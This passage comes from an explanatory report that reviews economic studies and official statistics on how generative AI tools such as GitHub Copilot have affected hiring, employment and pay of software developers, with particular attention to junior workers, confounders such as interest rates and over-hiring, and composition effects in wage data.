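The review changed the decision to buy Copilot at only about a fifth of firms, because some would have bought it anyway and others still did not. If the whole fall in hiring came from that fifth, those firms must have cut hiring much more than average. In the quarterly data, hiring fell by about 7% and adoption rose by 21.5 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a fall of roughly a third for those firms, or 29% in Raymond and Dillon's logarithmic calculation. For a typical firm that made 55 technical hires a quarter, the 7% reduced-form estimate means about 51 hires and the 29% adopter estimate about 39.

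The 29% figure applies only to firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, and it rests on the assumption that reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. It is also much less precise than the 7.6% figure. The margin of error runs from just above zero to about 14% for the 7.6% figure, and from a 61% fall to a 9% rise for the 29% figure.

#### Who lost out

The table converts Raymond and Dillon's quarterly estimates for these adopters into percentages.

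| Type of worker | Change in hiring | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Raymond and Dillon detected no change in the hiring of experienced engineers. They describe it as unaffected, but their estimate does not rule out a substantial fall or rise.

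The pattern across jobs is stronger evidence than the result for any single job. Raymond and Dillon had a language model read job descriptions from before 2023 and score how much of each role was coding. The scores ranged from 5% for design engineers to 47% for software engineers. Junior hiring fell in the four roles with the most coding and rose in the other four, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the code-heavy roles, and the estimates imply that adoption cuts that share to 52%. Raymond and Dillon suggest that coding is easier to separate from the rest of the job for junior workers than for experienced ones, as in Garicano's model.

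Departures of technical workers did not measurably rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Technical headcount did not measurably change either, but a year of reduced hiring would change it too little for the study to detect. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% cut in hiring means 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2% of its technical workforce.

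New recruits to experienced software engineering jobs were also more qualified. About 1.3 more years had passed since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Firms filled as many of these posts from inside as before but hired about 13% fewer people from outside. Part of the change may be a composition effect. If a firm's experienced hires average 8.7 years since their degree, and it stops hiring the 13% who have only three, the average rises to about 9.6 years even though the firm treats the other candidates as before.

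#### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. This matches the 29% estimate for adopters only by coincidence, since many of the firms had not adopted Copilot. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10% of the decline to Copilot if they apply the reduced-form estimate to every firm, and 19% if they count only firms that adopted because of a review. The share rises to 51% if every adopter cut hiring as deeply as those firms did. Hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot's enterprise launch, as interest rates rose. This complicates research that compares occupations by AI exposure, including the study of payroll records from the company ADP, because programmers were losing job openings for other reasons at the same time.

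### Why comparing adopters with other firms can mislead

Raymond and Dillon could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data if they had simply compared firms that eventually bought Copilot with firms that did not. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, technical hiring at the eventual adopters fell by about 10% relative to the other firms, which suggests that AI destroys jobs, but the adopters' technical headcount was about 7% higher than before, which suggests the opposite.

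Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. The eventual adopters were larger, more technical firms that had hired heavily in the boom of 2021. Their hiring therefore had more room to decline, but the people they had recruited stayed on the payroll. Earlier research on AI investment has a similar problem. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite work by Babina and colleagues showing that American firms that invested in AI in the 2010s grew faster in sales and employment. However, fast-growing firms may be the ones that can afford to invest.

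Hosseini and Lichtinger's study is broader than Raymond and Dillon's, covering 281,000 American firms in many industries. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job building generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, fewer than 4% of the total but with about 16% of the jobs. Junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters after the start of 2023, while senior employment kept growing faster than elsewhere, as it had since 2015. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters hired fewer junior workers. The rate at which junior workers left these firms also fell relative to other firms.

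The fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is early for AI to have replaced much work. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected automation. Firms may instead have been correcting the over-hiring of 2021. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes any shock that hit both equally, and found about the same fall. They also found no sign that juniors at adopting firms were more sensitive to interest rates. However, the result would be the same if firms had over-hired juniors in particular.

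Raymond and Dillon's design handles this problem better. In both studies, firms adjusted by hiring fewer juniors rather than by pushing people out. Both use Revelio's records, though, so an error there could affect both.

Comparisons over time are also less reliable because the content of jobs changes. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) covers 9.4 million American job postings from 2021 to mid-2025, but does not identify which firms used AI. From late 2023, employers advertised less work that AI can do. About half of the decline came from hiring for different jobs, and nearly 40% came from rewriting the tasks within similar jobs. A junior engineer hired in 2025 may therefore do different work from one hired in 2022.

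### Large firms, early tools and no data on pay

Raymond and Dillon studied established companies with an average of 8,284 employees and an average age of 47 years. Smaller firms may reorganise faster, or may use cheaper software development to take on more work and more people. The study also cannot show the effect on the national labour market, which could be smaller if graduates whom these firms turned away found jobs at smaller companies, or larger if adopting firms took customers from competitors that then cut jobs.

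The study covers one product, GitHub Copilot, and Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub. A finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring is awkward for Microsoft, so his employment there does not obviously bias the results in its favour. But outside researchers would need the same confidential sales records to check the results fully.

The study's timing is a bigger limitation, because Copilot then mainly completed code and answered questions. The data end in June 2025, before Anthropic and Cursor sold enterprise versions of their coding tools. Agents that finish whole assignments could replace more junior work, or begin to replace experienced engineers. Raymond and Dillon add that firms might hire more juniors again if they had expected too much of AI or began to run short of senior staff.

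None of these studies establishes what happened to developers' pay. The trials measured time and output, and METR's hourly rates paid developers for taking part. Raymond and Dillon state that their estimates leave out wages, and Hosseini and Lichtinger report findings on jobs, hires, departures and promotions.

Stricter requirements for experienced engineers don't necessarily show that firms value expertise more, so they don't clearly support the scarcity argument. If a post that used to go to someone with eight years' experience now goes to someone with nine at the same salary, the price of experience has fallen. Raymond and Dillon note that when other firms hire less, developers who keep their jobs also have fewer offers to use in asking for a raise.

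## Payroll and official records of software employment

Payroll records extend a year past the end of Raymond and Dillon's data and show employment by age and occupation, although they rarely show which employers use AI. Official surveys cover the whole country, but they are published later and include too few people to track small groups such as young developers.

### The ADP payroll study

ADP runs payroll for American employers with more than 26 million workers in total. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They included only firms that used ADP throughout, so that changes in ADP's client base would not distort the results. They ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups. The most exposed group includes software developers,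 accountants and customer service representatives, and the least exposed includes cleaners and home health aides.

Total employment at these firms rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It rose about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations, so the study shows no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, the exposed groups had about 89 in June 2026 and the others about 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore say that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups.

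About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. Each person who takes a less exposed job instead of an exposed one also widens the gap twice, by lowering one count and raising the other. If each group would have had 100 young workers, but five people became nursing assistants instead of taking exposed jobs, the counts would be 95 and 105. The gap would be nearly 10%, although only 5% of the exposed jobs had gone.

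Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%, within the range for less exposed occupations. The gap among young workers was 15% in July 2025 and has since widened.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their employers has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Lower hiring can shrink an age group quickly because people age out of it. Nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so the counts for those two dates cover almost entirely different people. If firms do not make up for the reduced hiring later, the shortfall should move into the 26–30 group over the next few years.

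Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether employment varied with how people used AI, using Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models. The data separate requests that hand over a task from those in which a person learns, checks work or refines a draft. In occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 2 points among older workers. Where people mainly used AI to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

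This is the pattern to expect if AI substitutes for beginners' tasks and complements experience. But conversations with one company's models are a rough guide to what employers do with AI. In any downturn, employers may also cut junior hiring first in occupations with many routine tasks, with or without AI.

### Software developers by age

Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between late 2022 and September 2025, according to slides that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) presented at a conference in January. In October 2026, the monthly dashboard from their lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, still showed that employment had fallen sharply for the youngest developers, fallen modestly for the next-youngest groups, and grown for older ones.

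Total employment in the occupation can hold steady despite such a fall. In November 2022, 7.4% of all workers in the sample were aged 22 to 25. If the share was the same among developers, a company with 1,000 developers would have had 74 in that age group, and a 20% fall would have removed about 15 of them. Growth of 1.6% among the other 926 would have kept the total at 1,000.

The growth among older developers is consistent with steady demand for experience, but some of it may come from existing employees getting older. Software companies hired heavily in 2021, and few people have left their jobs since. A developer hired at 27 that year was 32 by 2026, and so moved into an older age group without a new hire.

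### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarize their revised study in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). On whether AI is causing the changes, they write, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." Their main test compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth at firms that have used ADP since 2018. They then adjust for other differences between occupations.

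| Adjustment | Employment growth of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

#### Trends before ChatGPT

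Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, partly because many of these jobs could be done from home. By mid-2020, young people's employment in them had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. A critic could argue that the later decline in employment was the end of the same boom.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the relative position of exposed occupations had already returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. It has since fallen about 17 points further, and the end of a boom would not explain a decline that continued for more than three years after that return. The reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because firms that hired too many people can take a long time to start hiring again when few of their staff leave.

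The timing also suggests that AI did not cause the first part of the decline. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, with the fullest set of controls, the fall becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and attributes the earlier declines to factors that probably had nothing to do with AI. Meng and Chen (2026) point out in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* that similar relative declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Young people in these occupations may therefore suffer in most slumps.

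#### Interest rates and the hiring slump

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and firms that stop expanding usually cut hiring first. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that rates affect employment overall but argue that they are a poor explanation for the extra fall in entry-level hiring. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the estimate. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

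Their measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 interest rate increases affected office work. Meng and Chen cite Tucker's study of Census Bureau records, which attributes up to a quarter of a similar decline among young workers to monetary policy.

Another objection is that American employers have hired and dismissed fewer people since 2022, which hurts those who do not yet have a job. Young people in exposed occupations might suffer more because these jobs often require a degree, so a larger share of their workers start after age 22. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that need no degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, where the age of entry differs less between occupations.

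They also repeated the analysis without the technology sector, using firms that have been with ADP since 2021. The gap was 19.3 points for all occupations, 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms, so the pattern extends well beyond software. However, a test that leaves out developers cannot show why developers' employment fell. The over-hiring of 2021 remains a plausible cause of that fall, as does a 2022 change to US tax law that stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. Raymond and Dillon's estimates of Copilot's share of the hiring slump are also compatible with these causes.

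#### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the link between AI exposure and a falling share of junior hires. Many jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. Beginners may learn less from colleagues they rarely see, so firms that work remotely have a reason to hire fewer of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's own data to adjust for remote work, and the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They also looked at jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, and again found slower growth in the more exposed ones. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They conclude that the disagreement comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings instead of payrolls.

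The effects of AI and remote work on developers' employment are hard to separate, because nearly all developers are highly exposed to AI and can work from home. Employers that adopted remote work were also more likely to adopt generative AI later, so the two effects may reinforce each other.

#### Education

Adjusting for education weakens the evidence most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, their estimate falls from 17.9 to 9.1 points. At firms observed since 2021, it falls from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

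Two explanations fit this result. Graduates may have done badly for reasons unrelated to AI, for example because the pandemic disrupted their studies. In that case, the smaller estimate is the better one. But AI may be best at the textbook knowledge that universities teach, and adjusting for education would then remove part of AI's effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because more exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates. No occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates.

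Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at occupations in which more than 70% of workers have degrees. Employment in these occupations declined overall, and only somewhat more in those most exposed to AI. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment declined in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, a difference visible up to age 30. The evidence for an effect of AI is therefore clearer for clerks and receptionists than for developers. Employment fell among the youngest developers, but it also fell among young people in other graduate jobs.

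### Comparison with national surveys

The ADP sample is large but not representative. It contains few firms with fewer than ten employees and no firms that opened or closed during the period. Employment in the sample grew by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, about twice the 3.1% growth in US nonfarm payrolls. Graduates who joined new firms during the period do not appear in it, so a move from large firms to new ones could look like a loss of jobs.

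Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau survey, for 2022 to 2024. The table shows how much young workers' employment growth differed between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Industries | ADP sample | American Community Survey | Survey's margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 points | −2.2 points | −5.5 to +1.1 |
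| Professional services, information and finance | −23.1 points | −21.3 points | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points | +10.4 to +38.6 |

Across all industries, the survey shows a much smaller gap, which could easily be zero. Limiting the survey to the kinds of workers in ADP's data hardly changes this. Part of the difference from ADP may come from the survey's weights, which the Census Bureau revised in 2024 after changing its immigration estimates. Counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the gap to 4.7 points, which is still far below ADP's figure.

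The close agreement in professional services, information and finance matters more for software, because these sectors include computer systems design, software publishing, and finance and insurance, where half of American developers work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Two independent sources therefore show that young workers have done badly in exposed occupations in the part of the economy where developers are most common. The survey's margin of error is wide, so the match is less precise than the two numbers suggest.

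### "Computer programmers" and "software developers"

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official US employment figures, counts software developers and computer programmers as separate occupations. It describes developers as people who find out what users need, design a program, plan how its parts will work together and maintain it. Programmers write, modify and test the code. According to the Bureau, developers draw up designs for programmers to turn into code, although some developers write the code themselves. Many modern teams no longer divide the work this way, and people with the title of software engineer often do both the design and the coding.

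Slashdot's *US Programming Jobs Plunge 27.5% in Two Years* reported in March 2025 that, according to official figures, employment of programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while employment of developers had fallen by only 0.3%. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that the rise in programmers' unemployment looked at least partly like an early effect of AI.

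The contrast resembles the predictions of the task models. Programmers mainly do the task that AI took over, while developers also do the design work that remains. In Garicano's terms, the programmer's job is a weak bundle and the developer's is a stronger one.

But programmers are few enough for a change in job titles to matter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 121,200 programmers in 2024, while *National Employment Trends* on O*NET OnLine, a government guide to occupations, lists 1,693,800 developers for the same year. If the number of programmers fell 27.5% to reach 121,200, the loss was about 46,000 jobs, or less than 3% of the number of developers. Employers could have caused much of that loss by retitling programmers when they took on design work or when "programmer" began to sound old-fashioned.

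Adding the two occupations together avoids this problem. On the same rough figures, the combined total fell by about 51,000 from about 1.87 million, or just under 3%. The decline came while total US employment was growing, but it was much smaller than the headline about programmers suggests, and most of it happened before coding agents could carry out whole assignments.

Other counts differ on whether the number of developers is rising. ADP Research found that the United States employed fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Lemire (2026), a computer scientist, reports in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021, and The Economist's figures also show growth. The sources cover different periods and employers, so whether developer jobs appear to be growing or shrinking depends on the start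 date and the count used.

### Official projections to 2035

The Bureau publishes ten-year projections each year. The latest, from August 2026, still show developer employment growing about three times as fast as total employment, but they are noticeably less optimistic than previous rounds.

| Period | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2033 | +17.9% | −9.6% |
| 2024–2034 | +15.8% | −6% |
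| 2025–2035 | +10% | −7.3% |

The first two figures for developers come from earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics tables and a July summary (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The latest figure for programmers comes from Wagedex, a website that republishes official data. In its 2024 projections, the Bureau expected 1,961,400 developers in 2034. It now expects 1,892,600 in 2035, or 68,800 fewer.

The Bureau's count of developers rose from 1,693,800 in 2024 to 1,717,800 in 2025, or 1.4%, almost exactly the yearly growth that its older projection implied. The newer, lower projection therefore reflects lower expectations for later years, not weak employment so far.

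The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 106,100 openings a year for developers, testers and quality assurance analysts, of which only about 18,500 come from growth in the number of jobs. The other 87,600 or so would replace people who retire or change occupation. If employers left one in five of those posts empty because agents covered the work, nearly all the projected growth would disappear without anyone losing a job.

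The projections also assume that technology will progress at its historical pace. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that it extends past relationships into the future and has no data on how a faster pace would affect different industries. It warns that its methods would probably not give reasonable results if technology advanced much more rapidly than before. It also assumes full employment in the final year. The projections therefore show what would happen if AI turned out to be a normal technology, but they are not evidence that it will.

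### Studies that find no effect on employment

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises several studies that found no effect of AI on employment as a whole. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. A second Budget Lab study, which accounted for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations, reached the same conclusion, as did Eckhardt and Goldschlag. Johnston and Makridis, using US data to 2024, found that employment rose in the more exposed sectors.

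These findings are consistent with the ADP study, which also found no widespread job losses. They are weak evidence about software employment, because developers held about 1% of the country's 170.3 million jobs in 2025. If a tenth of developers lost their jobs, total employment would fall by about 0.1%, which no general survey could distinguish from noise.

#### Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard compared Danish workplaces that encouraged employees to use AI with those that did not. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they found the same pattern by age as in the United States, with employment declining among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. But employment changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged AI use, and Meng and Chen confirm that the decline among the young was not concentrated at those workplaces.

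The first finding makes purely American explanations, such as the change in US tax law, less likely. The second is evidence against AI as the cause, because a tool that replaces beginners should have the largest effect where people use it most. However, employees may use AI without their employer's encouragement, so encouragement is an imperfect measure of use. Employers that do not yet use AI might also hire fewer beginners because they expect to need fewer soon, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest for American firms.

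Junior hiring fell at the American firms that Raymond and Dillon, and separately Hosseini and Lichtinger, identified as AI adopters, which is the opposite of the Danish result. Buying a tool for programmers or advertising for someone to build AI into the business is a stronger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot, which may explain part of the difference. The Danish evidence is still the best reason to doubt that AI caused most of the fall in young people's employment.

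#### What a null result can rule out

A study may find no effect because there is none or because its data are too imprecise to detect one. Meng and Chen tried to measure how large a job loss could have gone undetected, starting with how much people use AI. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. That is about 36 hours saved per 100 hours of use.

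Meng and Chen then considered an extreme case, in which employers cut a job for every job's worth of time that AI saves. If one occupation used AI for 10 percentage points more of its working time than another, its employment would end up about 3.6% lower relative to the other's. When they repeated the Budget Lab's comparison with data from the Current Population Survey, they could rule out only losses above about 3.9%. The survey data are therefore compatible both with no job losses and with the extreme case. A second comparison, based on work by Bharat Chandar, was even less precise.

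They also compared growth from May 2022 to May 2025 across 686 occupations in the official employment statistics. Occupations one standard deviation higher in AI use grew 0.7% less, with a margin of error from about −2.2% to +0.8%. The margin would have to be less than half as wide for such data to rule out the extreme case.

The result depends on several assumptions, chiefly that the time people spend using AI rises in proportion to their occupation's measured exposure. Meng and Chen could not check this, because surveys of AI use do not report hours for individual occupations. They also chose some of their methods after seeing the results. The Budget Lab figure is so close to the threshold that small changes could have moved it across.

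The same reasoning is more informative for developers, who use AI far more than most people. Suppose they use it for half their working time and save 36 hours for every 100, as the average worker reports. If employers cut a job for every job's worth of time saved, they would employ roughly 17% fewer developers. Official counts instead show that the number of developers grew by 1.4% between 2024 and 2025. Either AI saves developers much less time than this, as some trials suggest, or companies have used most of the saved time to produce more software.

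## Records of software pay

The number of developers in the United States was still growing in 2025, but their pay could have risen or fallen over the same period. Job postings, payrolls, official surveys, staff surveys and freelance platforms all provide evidence on pay, but they disagree, in large part because they measure different things. For example, a job posting shows the pay offered to a new recruit, whereas a payroll mostly shows the pay of people who joined years ago.

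US consumer prices rose by about 10% between May 2022 and May 2025, so a developer whose salary rose 7% in those three years could buy less at the end than at the start.

### Advertised pay in job postings

On 17 September 2026 the Hiring Lab, a research group at the job site Indeed, published Jack Kennedy's report on advertised pay, which sorts occupations by how much of their required skill generative AI could perform or change. The most exposed third includes software development, IT support, data analysis, marketing and banking, and the least exposed includes nursing, cleaning and food service. Advertised pay has risen about 46% since 2021 in the most exposed third and 25% in the least exposed, according to Four-Leaf's *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026), an account of the report by a company that sells interview coaching. Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026)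 gives a rise of 39% for all postings.

Consumer prices rose by just over a quarter over the same years. After inflation, advertised pay rose by about 15% in the most exposed occupations and hardly at all in the least exposed. Pay in the two groups moved together for the first year after ChatGPT's release, and the gap opened around 2024.

Kennedy also estimated how much faster advertised pay grew in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release than would be expected from the trend in less exposed ones. He made three estimates, each holding a different factor constant.

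| What the estimate holds constant | Extra growth in advertised pay |
|---|---|
| Mix of occupations | 5.7% |
| Job title | 4.7% |
| Mix of seniority within each occupation | 2.4% (could be zero) |

All three estimates are far smaller than the gap between 46% and 25%. None shows that AI exposure lowered advertised pay.

#### Fewer junior posts and a higher average

Seniority matters so much because employers now advertise for more senior workers. Between 2021 and 2026, the entry-level share of salaried postings in the most exposed occupations fell from 29% to 10%, and the senior share rose from 22% to 47%. The least exposed occupations shifted the same way, but only about a third as far.

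A shift of this size can raise average pay a lot by itself. The pay rates in this table are invented, but the shares come from Indeed.

| Level | Advertised pay | Share of postings, 2021 | Share of postings, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level | $90,000 | 29% | 10% |
| Middle | $130,000 | 49% | 43% |
| Senior | $180,000 | 22% | 47% |
| Average pay | | $129,400 | $149,500 |

The average rises by about 16% although no post pays a dollar more than before. This is a pure composition effect.

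The example shows what a change in mix can do, but not how much of Indeed's 46% it explains. Duprey (2026) reports in *AI Is Hollowing Out Software Jobs* that advertised pay for senior posts alone rose 45% since 2021 in exposed occupations and 28% in less exposed ones, so senior posts themselves did become better paid.

However, much of the seniors' lead seems to date from before ChatGPT. Measured from 2021, the pay gap between more and less exposed jobs is large for senior posts but only about 2 points for entry-level ones. Measured from 2022, the gap is much more even across levels, and about 5 points at entry level. The difference between the two measures must come from 2021 and 2022, when technology firms were hiring heavily. Most of the underlying estimates are not statistically significant, so Indeed calls the pattern by seniority only suggestive.

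Indeed also warns that holding seniority constant may remove part of AI's effect, since AI may be the reason employers want more senior people. That objection is fair if the question is how AI has changed the average job on offer. But the scarcity argument is about the price of a given level of skill, so the 2.4% estimate is more relevant to it.

#### Problems with the categories

The requirements for a job level can change over time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization,'*, reports the consulting firm PwC's finding that employers have changed what they ask for in entry-level roles. If a company adds "three years' experience" to a $90,000 junior post, a researcher may count it as a middle-level post the following year. The junior share and average middle-level pay then both fall, although the job and its salary are the same.

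The figures also cover only postings that state a salary, which several states, including California, have begun to require since 2021. If the new rules brought more Californian postings into the data, they would have raised average advertised pay for developers, whose median pay is $174,410 in California and $135,980 nationally.

An earlier analysis by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing pay for the same job title in the same county a year apart. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, advertised pay grew 2.9% for salaried jobs of all kinds, close to the rate of inflation, and 1.7% for hourly jobs. In software development, advertised hourly pay fell. Employers are more likely to hire contractors, interns and beginners by the hour, so developers with the least bargaining power seem to have done worst.

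Indiana job postings from the data company Lightcast show the same general pattern as Indeed's. According to InContext's *Is AI affecting Indiana's labor market?*, advertised pay, adjusted for inflation, rose faster in AI-exposed occupations than in others.

### Base pay on company payrolls

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used ADP payroll records to track annual base pay after inflation, and found little difference in its growth by age or by AI exposure. Over the same period, the employment of young workers in exposed occupations fell far behind that of their peers, so employers seem to have adjusted mainly through hiring rather than pay.

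To check for a composition effect, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship with exposure, while starting pay for older new hires rose modestly faster in exposed jobs. These differences were all small compared with the gap in employment.

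Indeed's postings and ADP's payrolls are therefore more consistent than they first appear. Both show employers offering somewhat more to experienced recruits in exposed occupations. The payrolls also show that the recruits' existing colleagues did not get the increase. This weakens the scarcity argument, because employers should have had to pay more to keep experienced people if they had become much harder to replace.

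Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest two reasons pay might have moved so little. AI may remove both routine and expert tasks, and in Autor and Thompson's model these two changes push pay in opposite directions. Pay may also be slow to adjust. Employers rarely cut salaries, so they usually lower real pay by letting raises fall behind inflation. If a company froze a $150,000 salary while prices rose 3% a year, the salary would lose about 8% of its buying power in three years, but the first year's loss would be hard to tell from an ordinary bad year.

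Young software developers are a slight exception. After ChatGPT's release, pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than pay for older developers, though the gap shrank towards the end of the data. Firms may have hired fewer of the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average for the age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention that the supply of young developers may have fallen, which would both raise their pay and reduce hiring.

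The main weakness of these data is that base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the highly paid occupations most exposed to AI. A senior engineer at a large technology company might have a base salary of $200,000 and receive another $200,000 in shares. If her employer doubled the value of her annual share grant, ADP's base pay records would show no change.

### Official wage statistics

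The official wage survey covers far more employers than ADP does. The table compares the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for software developers in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, with those for May 2025, which Wagedex republishes.

| Developers' annual pay | May 2022 | May 2025 | Change in dollars | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $71,280 | $82,460 | +16% | +5% |
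| Median | $127,260 | $135,980 | +7% | −3% |
| 90th percentile | $198,100 | $214,670 | +8% | −1% |
| Average | $132,930 | $148,100 | +11% | +1% |

The median developer's salary bought slightly less in 2025 than in 2022, and so did the salary at the 90th percentile. Lemire, however, concludes from the average and the 90th percentile that pay is slightly up.

Pay rose most among the lowest-paid workers. Employers may have had to offer beginners more, or they may have hired fewer beginners, which would have left a larger share of people with some experience in the lowest-paid tenth. The official data do not record experience, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

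The average rose more than the median, which suggests large gains at the very top. If salaries increase roughly linearly between the published percentiles, the average could have risen by about $15,000 only if average pay for the best-paid tenth grew by around $60,000, from about $230,000 in 2022 to $290,000 in 2025. This is a rough inference, and part of the jump may come from the way the Bureau estimates the highest salaries, since these amounts are surprisingly high for figures that leave out most bonuses.

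Developers' pay grew slightly more slowly than average pay across all American jobs between May 2022 and May 2025. The average was $61,900 in May 2022 and, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), $69,770 in May 2025. Developers earned 2.15 times the average in 2022 and 2.12 times in 2025.

Total wages rose more than pay per developer. The survey counted about 1.53 million developers in 2022 and 1.69 million in 2025. Multiplying by average pay gives total wages of $204 billion in 2022 and $250 billion in 2025, an increase of 23%, or 11% after inflation. Nearly all of the real increase came from the 10% growth in jobs.

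Computer programmers' pay has changed little, although their numbers have fallen sharply. *Computer Programmers salary* reports, from official data, that their median pay was $98,670 in May 2024. A year later it was $100,390, an increase of 1.7%, compared with 2.2% for developers and inflation of 2.4%. Developers earned about 35% more than programmers in both years. Fewer jobs with nearly steady pay is roughly consistent with Garicano's account of weak bundles, although one year is a short test and employers may have moved the best-paid programmers into developer jobs.

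The official figures are slow to reflect changes in pay because the Bureau builds each year's estimate from three years of surveys. Wagedex notes that they exclude the self-employed. The latest figures are for May 2025, before coding agents could reliably complete whole assignments.

#### A study that finds lower wages but no fewer jobs

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), economists at the investment firm Apollo, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the ADP study. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure to AI from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Real wage growth in the most exposed occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, but they found no detectable effect on employment. They infer that firms took the gains from AI by holding down pay.

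The effect was concentrated among low earners, at 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% among service workers. Top earners showed no significant effect. Developers are in the top 6% of occupations by median pay, so this study gives little reason to expect their pay to fall and no reason to expect it to rise. Low-paid workers in the United States received unusually large raises in 2021 and 2022, and their wage growth would have slowed when those raises ended, with or without AI.

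### What existing staff report

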